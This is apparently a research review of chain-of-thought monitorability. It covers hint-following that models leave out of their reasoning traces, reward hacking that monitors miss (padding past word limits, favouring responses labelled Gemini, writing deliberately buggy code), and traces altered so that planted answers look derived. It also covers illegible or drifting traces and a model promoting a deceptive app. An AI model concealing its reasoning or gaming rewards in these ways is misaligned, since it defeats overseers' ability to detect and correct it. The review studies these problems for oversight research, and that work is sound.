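For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, they calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. This comes to 11,662 at the maximum context length. Each unit is a basic operation such as adding two numbers, so the bound does not mean that the model can take thousands of steps of reasoning in its head. Doubling the context adds only 20 operations, while each new written token gives the model another full pass through its layers.

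The bound shows that there is a limit, but not which tasks exceed it. The necessity argument also doesn't apply to tasks that are hard for reasons other than needing a long chain of steps, such as depending on a fact the model barely knows.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether models depend more on their written steps when a task is hard. Jia and Mu took traces that led to correct answers, changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model then got the wrong answer, they counted the error as having spread. They used problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

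| Test | Gemma-2-9B-IT: accuracy | Errors that spread | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Errors that spread | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: accuracy | Errors that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Gemma mostly ignored planted errors on easy problems but followed them much more often on hard ones. The pattern also held within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. There, the share of planted errors that the model followed ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The pattern was much weaker in the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained specifically for reasoning, perhaps because it checks its steps more.

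Human annotators thought the automatic labels overstated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they found 24% of planted errors spread there, compared with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order stayed the same but the gap shrank. A model may also follow a planted error because it can't recognize the mistake, which is more likely on a hard task. The test therefore shows that the text influences the answer, but only suggests that the model needed it.

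*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) applied the necessity argument to hints. A model can follow a simple hint without reasoning about it, but if it has to do a calculation to decode the hint, that calculation may need to appear in the trace. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families, using 60 GPQA questions that each model could usually answer.

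With simple hints, every model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. This is encouraging, but the models may have ignored the complex hints because they failed to work them out or were less inclined to use them. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence of how open they would be when strongly influenced.

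### Less disclosure on harder questions

The hints got harder in that experiment, but Xiong and colleagues kept the same kinds of simple hint and made the questions harder. They tested their two models on logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, using 200 puzzles in each of three sizes. The monitorability score, g-mean², fell as the puzzles got larger. It was also lower on GPQA-Diamond than on easier science questions from MMLU.

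Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar pattern in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models they tested acknowledged hints less often on GPQA than on MMLU. Overall, models often acknowledged a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to an easy question itself, but may rely on the hint when a question is too hard for it, without making this clear in the text. Another possible explanation is that a wrong hint on an easy question contradicts an answer the model can find, which gives it a conflict to write about. On a hard question, the model may have no firm answer of its own, so the hint can influence its choice without any visible disagreement. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

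Some of the drop in g-mean² could also be noise, because models make more mistakes on hard questions and so match the hinted wrong answer by chance more often.

### How both findings can hold

Boppana and colleagues measured when the model settled on its answer and whether the text showed this. Xiong and colleagues measured whether the text mentioned one influence on the answer. A trace can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

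Suppose a model gets two medical questions, each with a false claim that a professor favours a particular answer. The easy one asks which organ produces insulin, and the professor supposedly says the liver. When the model follows the hint, it has settled on "liver" by the first sentence of its reasoning. It still discusses all four options at length before writing that it will defer to the professor.

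The hard question gives a patient's test results and asks for one of four diagnoses. The model uses the results to rule out two diagnoses and can't decide between the other two. It then chooses the professor's diagnosis, writing only that it "fits the fatigue better". The numbers below are invented.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts giving the hinted answer, without the hint and with it | 0% → 20% | 30% → 60% |
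| When a probe can read the final answer | First sentence | Last few sentences |
| When the text shows the final answer | Last few sentences | Last few sentences |
| Hinted answers whose trace mentions the hint | 95% | 5% |

Although the reasoning about insulin is performative, a monitor would catch 95% of the answers that the hint changed. The reasoning about the diagnosis is genuine, since the answer emerges near the end, but the monitor would catch far fewer of the changed answers. The hint accounts for half of the hinted answers (30 of the 60 points), and the traces mention it in only 5%, so the monitor's true positive rate is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

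*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like the hard question. Qwen3-8B had to sort patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. They counted written reasoning as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without it.

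Even in those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the record's "query on thyroxine" field influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either fact as a reason in its traces. It needed the trace to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could affect the result without the model writing about it.

The influence seems to have worked through the reasoning. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and added the missing fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, the fact had just 7% of its full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other field. So an influence can shape a genuine chain of reasoning without appearing in it.

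Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces reliably reveal an influence only if the model has to spend a sustained run of steps on it. This would explain much of the conflict. A complex hint takes several steps to work out, so it would appear in the trace, while a simple hint takes almost none and may not appear, however much reasoning the question itself requires. This is still a hypothesis, and their experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. A model could also get full marks on their score by listing every fact as influential.

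A monitor's success at detecting an influence on an answer doesn't prove that the trace helped. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a monitor identify which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a rule that used only the final answer.

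### Models often show reasoning they don't need

If models revealed a hint's influence mainly out of necessity, they should hide it more often when they can work out the hint without writing. Dhoot tested this with five families of encoded hints, including arithmetic and elimination puzzles, each at three levels of difficulty. Dhoot measured necessity as the model's accuracy at decoding the hint with written reasoning minus its accuracy when forced to answer immediately. A model that decodes a hint 100% of the time with reasoning and 30% without it scores 0.7.

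Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning depended on both the model and the task. Almost all the models could solve the elimination puzzles immediately, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning. Most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The need for written reasoning also didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Within a task family, accuracy without reasoning stayed largely flat, so a model that could decode the easiest version usually did about as well on the hardest. An overseer therefore can't assume that a task requires a visible trace because it looks hard, or because another model needed one.

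Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning also had little or no correlation with whether it concealed the hint. When models followed the hint, they failed to mention it less than 30% of the time in every combination of model and task, even when they could have decoded it without writing. They often wrote out reasoning they didn't need. This habit helps oversight now, but further training can change it, as Dhoot warns. It is therefore a weaker safeguard than necessity, which comes from a limit in the architecture that further training can't change.

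These results come from a small set of questions and hints, and the models had no instruction or incentive to conceal anything. Formatting problems may also make the reasoning seem somewhat more necessary than it was, because gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B often failed to give any answer when forced to respond immediately.

### When training makes a hard problem easy

As a model improves, it may stop needing written reasoning for problems that once required it. It could learn to reach the answer internally and keep writing the old steps, which would then be performative. Ordinary RLVR wouldn't discourage this, since the verifier checks only the answer. This account is an inference from comparisons between models and between tasks. None of these studies followed the same problems through RLVR to see whether the model stopped needing its trace.

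*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure of how much a model can do without writing, defined so that ordinary reinforcement learning can't change it. Training may teach a model to make better use of its layers, but tasks that need a longer chain of steps than the architecture allows will still need text.

Pass rate is a poor guide to whether a model needs a reasoning trace to solve a problem. A model might solve two problems 95% of the time with reasoning, but without it solve the first 90% of the time and the second only 1% of the time. Both count as easy in a training set, but only the second requires a trace. A developer would also have to measure accuracy without reasoning to tell them apart.

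This may partly explain why the copy that Xiong and colleagues trained on easy problems could still write monitorable traces. Those problems had high pass rates, but many may still have needed written reasoning. Even if they didn't, the copy could have kept a habit of mentioning hints.

Leaving hard problems out of training carries a different risk, because traces may become less reliable on problems harder than those the model trained on. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Every training trace was valid, and no training problem needed more than 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of the correct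 answers had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formatting errors but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss.

Luck probably explains some of the correct answers with invalid traces, but not all. About 18% of the hardest problems had a correct answer with an invalid trace, and 42% had a wrong answer. If nearly all the wrong answers also had invalid traces, then about 30% of invalid traces ended in a correct answer, twice the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. These models learned by imitating solutions, so the result may not carry over to RLVR, which rewards correct answers even when the trace is invalid.

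## Whether people and weaker models can read the traces

A trace can contain the model's real reasoning and still be unreadable. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could give its tokens completely different meanings that people can't work out. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which the line "Ear illusions" comes shortly before the steps for the final code.

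Readable text doesn't guarantee that a monitor will succeed either. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues) divides a monitor's errors into two parts. The information gap is how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from the trace, and the elicitation error is how badly it judges an output. In one of the paper's examples, a model works out in plain English that half of a snowball remains, then answers −50 because the verifier accepts any negative number. The monitor can read all of the text, but nothing in it indicates that the model is cheating.

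### How researchers measure legibility

The easiest method is to have another model grade the trace. Emmons and colleagues first tested their grader on deliberately damaged traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to half of the maximum or less. They then graded five models on difficult tests such as GPQA and AIME. Average legibility scores ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A different grader gave Qwen3 only 93.6%, so small differences between models may come from the grader.

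Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers because hard tasks can confuse a model and make its text worse, and they don't want to measure capability. But this excludes many of the traces that matter most to someone overseeing a model on hard problems. A capable grader may also follow text that a person couldn't.

Human checkers provide more direct evidence. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The time limit penalizes length as well as unclear writing, so a long solution can do badly even if every line is clear.

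A third method uses a weak model as the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) give a small model the first part of a trace and check whether it can finish the problem. They call the small model's average accuracy over many cut-off points the trace's transfer utility. A trace could score well just by stating the answer early, but the ranking of reasoning models stayed similar when the small model saw only the text before the answer appeared.

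Researchers can also remove the unreadable passages and see whether the model still reaches the right answer. Jose did this in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), using an AI judge to look for meaningless text. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, frontier models sometimes wrote illegible passages within otherwise valid traces, and removing those passages considerably lowered performance. The models were apparently using text that people couldn't read. But deleting any part of a trace may disrupt a model, so a fair test compares this drop with the drop from deleting the same amount of readable text.

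Researchers disagree about how common such passages are. Jose found them in DeepSeek-R1's traces, while Emmons and colleagues gave the same model a legibility score of 99.2%. One participant in *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on LessWrong, says that R1's traces are usually legible and that OpenAI's o3 is the outlier. Another replies that some people blamed Jose's result on the companies hosting R1, but that this did not fully explain it.

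### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues first showed that rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to read. They used PPO to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each question in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors checking its solutions became slower and less accurate.

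The contractors' accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, which may suggest that legibility declines most on hard problems. But the researchers sorted the questions by the model's accuracy separately at each stage, so the hardest quarter after training may have contained different questions from the hardest quarter before it.

Their remedy was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. Each round has four steps:

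1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from earlier rounds.
2. Tell the prover at random to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. Reward a helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights and repeat.

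Over the rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and contractors checked them faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read.

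Part of the legibility tax may arise because the model uses the same text to find the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. This improved legibility without lowering accuracy, but the paper leaves human evaluation to future work. An overseer would also read the second model's account of the solution instead of the trace that produced it.

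### Problems the checker can't solve

The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study checked grade-school problems that they could probably have solved themselves, so the results may not apply to problems beyond the checker's ability. Roytburg and colleagues used harder problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. They had two much weaker models, with about one and four billion parameters, read 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models.

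In mathematics and logic, traces with higher transfer utility were also easier for weak monitors to verify. The relationship was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts. A reader can check a derivation step it would never have found, but not a fact it doesn't know. Legibility may therefore help a weaker checker more with a hard proof than with an obscure diagnosis. None of these studies trained a model to be legible and then tested its traces on people who couldn't solve the problems.

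Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate models write the least useful traces for weaker readers, but their rankings give this mixed support. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of 12 for transfer utility, while the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The correlation calculated from only the 12 models' overall rankings is about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

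### Why traces become unreadable

Some of the suggested causes of unreadable text would make the difficulty of training problems matter, while others would not.

Strange text may be left over from lucky attempts, since GRPO also reinforces the useless tokens in a successful rollout. If an odd phrase has no effect on success, its rewards and penalties cancel out on average, but chance can still push it up or down in any one group. The typical size of this push is the same on hard and easy problems, because the squared advantages in an informative group of eight always add up to eight.

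However, the pattern of boosts and penalties differs between hard and easy problems. Suppose an odd phrase appears in one of eight rollouts. If only one rollout is correct, as on a hard problem, the phrase usually gets a penalty of 0.38 but occasionally gets a boost of 2.65. If seven are correct, it usually gets a boost of 0.38 but occasionally gets a penalty of 2.65. Hard problems may therefore be more likely to make an odd phrase habitual after a few lucky successes. This would fit the connective filler that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found after training on hard problems, though words like "therefore" are still readable.

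Pressure to be brief could also lead a model to write in a private shorthand that others can't read. A token cap puts the most pressure on hard problems, so if this happens, training on harder problems should make traces denser, at least under a tight cap.

If training does little to keep a model close to its starting point, the model's language can drift whatever the difficulty of the problems. Problems that the model never solves might limit the drift if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its earlier style. The style of the starting model may matter too. Participants in *The unintelligibility is ours* speculate that later OpenAI models inherited odd words such as "marinade" from o3's traces. One of them argues that o3's repeated nonsense words came almost entirely from safety training, and that earlier training had mainly shifted the meanings of words. None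 of this is a reason to expect harder training problems to make traces less readable.

Language mixing is a milder problem, since a translator could fix much of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese, and according to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing improved readability but lowered performance. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. If models get stuck more often on hard questions, they may also mix languages more often on them, but that wouldn't show that training on hard problems causes the mixing.

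### Language drift on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller suggest a more direct link with difficulty, arguing that RLVR changes a model's language mainly when the task requires behaviour that the model can't already produce. To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, using RLVR in one version and supervised training on worked solutions in the other, and repeated each version five times. Three other small models then tried to guess the answer each trace led to from part of the trace, without seeing the question.

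| Base model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility of RLVR traces compared with supervised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.01 |

The last column compares versions with similar accuracy and combines the results from ten cut-off points. Judging by the size of other results in the paper, it probably adds up the differences at those points. If so, the average gap for Llama is only about three percentage points.

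The pattern fits the theory, since Qwen could already solve most of the problems and its traces lost no legibility. The task was hardest for Gemma, but its traces lost less legibility than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that a model that rarely succeeds gets too few useful updates to change much. If so, language should drift most when problems are hard enough to require new behaviour but the model still solves them often enough to learn.

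They also had the five copies of each model read one another's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR copies were worse at this than the supervised copies, although they had the same starting model and training problems. A developer therefore can't assume that a copy of a model trained in the same way will be able to read its traces.

The evidence is still fairly weak. The three models differ in more than their familiarity with the task, and supervised training taught them a conventional style that the readers probably knew. A reader may also fail to guess the answer because the reasoning is bad. In one example, Llama's reasoning is easy to read but confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

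Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward, and suggest that improving monitorability at the frontier may therefore be impossible without harming performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift rises whenever a model stops doing something that people do, including making mistakes. If people give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning but gives a wrong answer once in a thousand attempts, its drift is 0.37. If the model improves to one error in a million, its drift rises to 1.06, although its reasoning is just as readable.

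They reply that if people usually fail at a task, a model that writes the same flawed reasoning as people but gets the right answer must be using words differently. However, the model could instead write a correct derivation that people can easily follow, even if they rarely find it themselves.

No published study appears to have varied the difficulty of the training problems and measured legibility directly. Xiong and colleagues varied difficulty but measured monitorability, while Sullivan and Koller trained every model on the same problems. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measured legibility with Emmons and colleagues' method but varied the reward. Training only for correctness lowered the legibility score by 2.1 points, and training only for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. A simple first test would be to apply the same grader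 to the copies Xiong and colleagues trained on easy problems and those they trained on hard ones.

### What developers report about current models

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. An overseer's main problem with Astra is therefore missing text, which a legibility score wouldn't measure.

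Much of the gap closes when the two models' traces are equally long, but some differences remain. In a test where a patient's opinion influences the answer to a health question, Astra's traces give reasons that look independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often describes a workaround as normal code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol writes more openly that it is bypassing a constraint. Although OpenAI calls Astra's wording less legible, a person can read it easily, and the problem is closer to a lack of faithfulness.

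Anthropic describes a loss of legibility in the stricter sense. It says the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models and contains more jargon.

These descriptions are hard to compare without a common test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends standardized measures of how clear, coherent and faithful traces are, and recommends that developers report the results in model cards once these measures exist.

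## Difficulty compared with reward design and other causes

The difficulty of training problems can affect what an overseer learns from a model's traces, but so can what developers reward, what training comes before and after RLVR, and whether developers reward monitorability itself. If these other choices matter much more than difficulty, choosing the mix of problems carefully will do little to keep traces monitorable.

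### Training with a flawed reward

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. They trained three open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano) on three tasks:

- **Length:** The prompt sets a word limit, but the model earns the reward only by exceeding it.
- **Judging:** The prompt asks for a fair comparison of two responses that people rated equally, but the reward favours the one labelled as Gemini's over the one labelled as Claude's.
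- **Coding:** The prompt asks for a correct program, but the reward goes only to programs that pass at least one of ten tests and fail at least one.

They also trained control copies on the same prompts with a correct reward. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the trace but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. This judgment is harder than spotting a hint's influence because the prompt contains no clue to look for.

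The table gives averages over the three models. A "hack" is an output that satisfies the flawed reward instead of doing the stated task. The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

| Task | Outputs that were hacks | g-mean² | g-mean² with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Judging | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the length task, the traces were mostly about staying within the limit, while some answers ran to three times it. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

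The paper's title says that flawed rewards degrade monitorability, but the experiment shows only that monitorability was low, not that it fell. There is no meaningful starting score to compare with, because a model that hasn't yet learned to hack gives the monitor almost nothing to detect. The low scores also don't mean that the hacks were hard to catch, since anyone who saw the output of the length task could have counted the words.

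The flawed reward doesn't have to contradict the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers, the average score hardly changed (0.19 compared with 0.21). gpt-oss-120b scored higher without the limit, because its traces listed many topics to cover and the monitor could predict a long answer from them.

### Teaching the model to describe its reward

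Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward:

1. Train the model once, regularly saving its outputs on 50 held-out prompts and the rewards they earned.
2. Show another model the outputs for the five prompts where rewards varied most, and ask it for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
3. Keep the guess that most increases the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt.
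4. Start training again with this description in the prompt for half of the rollouts, but update the model as if the description had not been there.

The model then learns to bring up the description without being given it. On the coding task, one trace contained the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%, and average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

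The models' average hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method makes a bad reward easier to discover but doesn't stop most of the hacking. It also needs a second training run, and it caused more false alarms on the control copies, especially on the judging task. In that task, the correct reward was given for scoring the two responses equally, and the generated description said to do so "regardless of response quality". A monitor could reasonably flag that instruction, because equal scores are fair only if the responses are equally good.

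Yan and Hewitt didn't vary difficulty, but it affects their coding scores. The control copies produced "hacks" on 11–15% of problems just by writing buggy programs. Harder problems would lead to more honest failures and make them more difficult to tell from deliberate ones.

### When rewards on the output and the trace conflict

A 2026 framework predicts when rewarding the trace will make it less transparent. It treats the total reward as the sum of an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a trace reward, which depends only on the reasoning text. It assumes that traces start out transparent, then sorts pairs of rewards into three kinds:

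- **In conflict:** Text that earns a high trace reward can't describe the reasoning needed for a high output reward. This happens if the model can pass a coding test only by cheating, but loses points whenever its trace mentions cheating.
- **Orthogonal:** Some text can earn the trace reward and still describe the reasoning. A reward for writing in capital letters changes the style but hides nothing.
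- **Aligned:** Earning the trace reward requires reasoning that also improves the output, as when the reward favours sound steps.

The framework was tested on two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty created a conflict by forcing the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize. The framework classifies rewards before training, so these were predictions made in advance, though two tasks are a small test.

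The framework doesn't explain Yan and Hewitt's results, because they rewarded only outputs. The framework mainly concerns reasoning that a model has to do in its trace, and a model can exceed a word limit or favour the response labelled "Gemini" without writing down any reasoning.

Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward the content of the trace, so a harder mix of problems doesn't create a conflict on its own. But as Korbak and colleagues point out, training can put pressure on traces even when the reward isn't computed from them. Some of these pressures are harmless on easy problems but create a conflict on hard ones.

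A token cap is the clearest example, because the model can write out a short solution to an easy problem in full but may have to skip or compress steps on a hard one.

Xiong and colleagues used a cap of 4,096 tokens, so such a conflict might partly explain the low monitorability of the copy they trained on hard problems. However, when they trained on the mixed set, raising the cap made traces less monitorable, so the cap wasn't causing a serious conflict there. Training on the hard set with a higher cap would show whether the cap caused a serious conflict on hard problems.

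A penalty for traces that admit to guessing could have a similar effect. The model can earn the full reward on an easy problem through sound reasoning, without guessing. On a hard problem, a large share of its right answers may come from luck, so the penalty favours guesses that look like derivations.

### What other training stages contribute

RLVR is usually one stage of several, and much of a model's openness about hints may come from the others. Dhoot measured this in four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, taken after each stage of its training:

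1. pretraining on general text
2. supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses
3. direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns to favour the better of two responses
4. RLVR

Each checkpoint answered each of 100 questions 20 times, with a wrong answer planted in metadata in the prompt. Dhoot chose questions that the pretrained model could usually answer or at least got right in two of four attempts. An AI judge identified which of the attempts that followed the planted answer had traces that hid its influence.

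The pretrained model followed the hint about a tenth of the time and had the highest rate of concealment. That rate is weak evidence about its honesty, because most of the traces counted as concealing were long, repetitive text that never engaged with the metadata. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the hint almost twice as often but concealed this in only 43% of those cases. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and then followed the metadata.

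DPO raised concealment to over 50%. The model now often changed a number or dropped a minus sign in its traces so that the planted answer seemed to follow from the calculation. RLVR made the model follow the hint less often but hardly changed the rate of concealment.

The largest change therefore came before RLVR, although the pretrained model's formatting problems make it look larger than it was. The rise after DPO is easier to interpret, but part of it could come from a change in which hints the model followed. If a model follows 20 hints and conceals its use of 9, its concealment rate is 45%. If it then stops following two of the hints it would have admitted using, the rate rises to 50% even though no trace has become less honest. The altered calculations are better evidence that DPO changed how the model reasoned.

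This evidence comes from one model, and its developers didn't vary the difficulty of the RLVR problems. Even if RLVR has a small effect on average, an unusually hard or easy mix of problems could have a larger one.

Developers of other open-weight models have also shaped traces outside RLVR. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on traces selected and edited for readability. It later trained R1 with a harmlessness reward model that evaluated the traces as well as the answers. MiniMax trained M1's traces heavily against a reward model and had to correct the reward model repeatedly because it favoured length. Moonshot penalized length so strongly that Kimi K2's reasoning was at most a paragraph long.

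Qwen3's developers removed traces that showed guesswork from the data they used before RLVR. On hard problems, this could inadvertently train the model on disguised guesses, because lucky answers would stay in the data only if their traces didn't look like guesses.

These stages limit what a developer can learn from experiments on difficulty. Both models in Xiong and colleagues' study had learned to write long traces before the experiment, and neither went through further preference training afterwards. A difference between easy and hard RLVR might be larger or smaller if training started from a different model, and a later stage might erase it.

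### Rewarding monitorability directly

A developer could also train the model to be monitorable instead of hoping that the right problems will make it so. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, built 3,810 pairs of prompts for this purpose. The prompts in each pair are identical except that one adds a piece of evidence, a suggested answer, a request to underperform or an incentive to deceive.

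In the reinforcement learning method, an AI judge reads only the final answer and checks whether it matches the result the added text was meant to produce. The same judge separately reads only the trace and checks whether the model writes that it relied on the added text and commits to that result.

| | Trace states reliance | Trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

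A model earns the most reward by following the added text and saying so, even when the text asks for a wrong or deceptive answer. The reward also penalizes some honest traces. In one training problem, someone spends two thirds of $150, and the prompt suggests that $50 is left. A model that calculates $50 itself and says the suggestion matches its result loses 2 points, while one that claims to have relied on the suggestion gains 4. All the suggested answers in the training data were correct, so the model would face this choice whenever it could solve the problem unaided. The reward is therefore most likely to teach false claims of reliance on easy problems and to reward true ones on hard problems.

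Fu and colleagues tried two other methods that could avoid this problem. In supervised training, the model imitated traces it had written under private instructions to explain what role the added text played, even when the text played none. In distillation, a frozen copy of the model with similar instructions scored each token of the trained model's own traces.

### Scores and their limits

To evaluate the models, Fu and colleagues used an upper and a lower bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the added text changed. In the earlier example, a hint accounted for two thirds of the hinted answers and the monitor flagged half of them, which gave a corrected true positive rate of 0.75. That is the upper bound, because it assumes every flag fell on an answer the hint had changed. If the flags instead covered all of the other third, the monitor caught only 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 0.25 of the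 changed answers. The gap between the bounds is wide when models often give the hinted answer without the hint, which is more likely on hard questions.

The table gives the lower and upper scores, averaged over three monitors. Each score is the lower or upper bound multiplied by the monitor's true negative rate on prompts with the added text, so it isn't quite the usual g-mean².

| Model | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
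|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.63–0.68 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.63–0.67 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.37–0.46 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.53–0.66 | 0.42–0.53 |

The gains were large for Mistral, which started lowest, and modest for the Qwen models. Some of the averages cover different tasks before and after training, because a task is dropped when the added text no longer has a measurable effect. With one monitor, the reported gain for Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning is 0.028, but it is 0.010 on the ten tasks scored both times.

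Scores fell sharply on some tasks. When Qwen3.5-4B was prompted to get science questions wrong, its upper score with the Llama monitor dropped from 0.80 to 0.24 after reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary questions, and their reward didn't include it, so any loss of capability is unknown.

To guard against gaming, they used a training judge that was a different model from the three evaluation monitors. If a model had only learned phrases that raise the judge's score, the other monitors should have given it lower scores. But a false claim of reliance would mislead any monitor that reads only the trace. They also didn't test models instructed to hide information or avoid detection.

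Scores can improve without the model disclosing more about the same behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes revelation, where the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy, from replacement, where both its reasoning and its behaviour change. The paper's method keeps the model's output for a given prompt and trace close to the original model's but allows the traces themselves to change, so both revelation and replacement can raise the score.

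In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the change was close to revelation. The model has to promote a VPN app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it refused to deceive users, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training, its answer was just as deceptive, but it wrote in its trace that it was promoting privacy to get more downloads, which made the trace more useful to an overseer.

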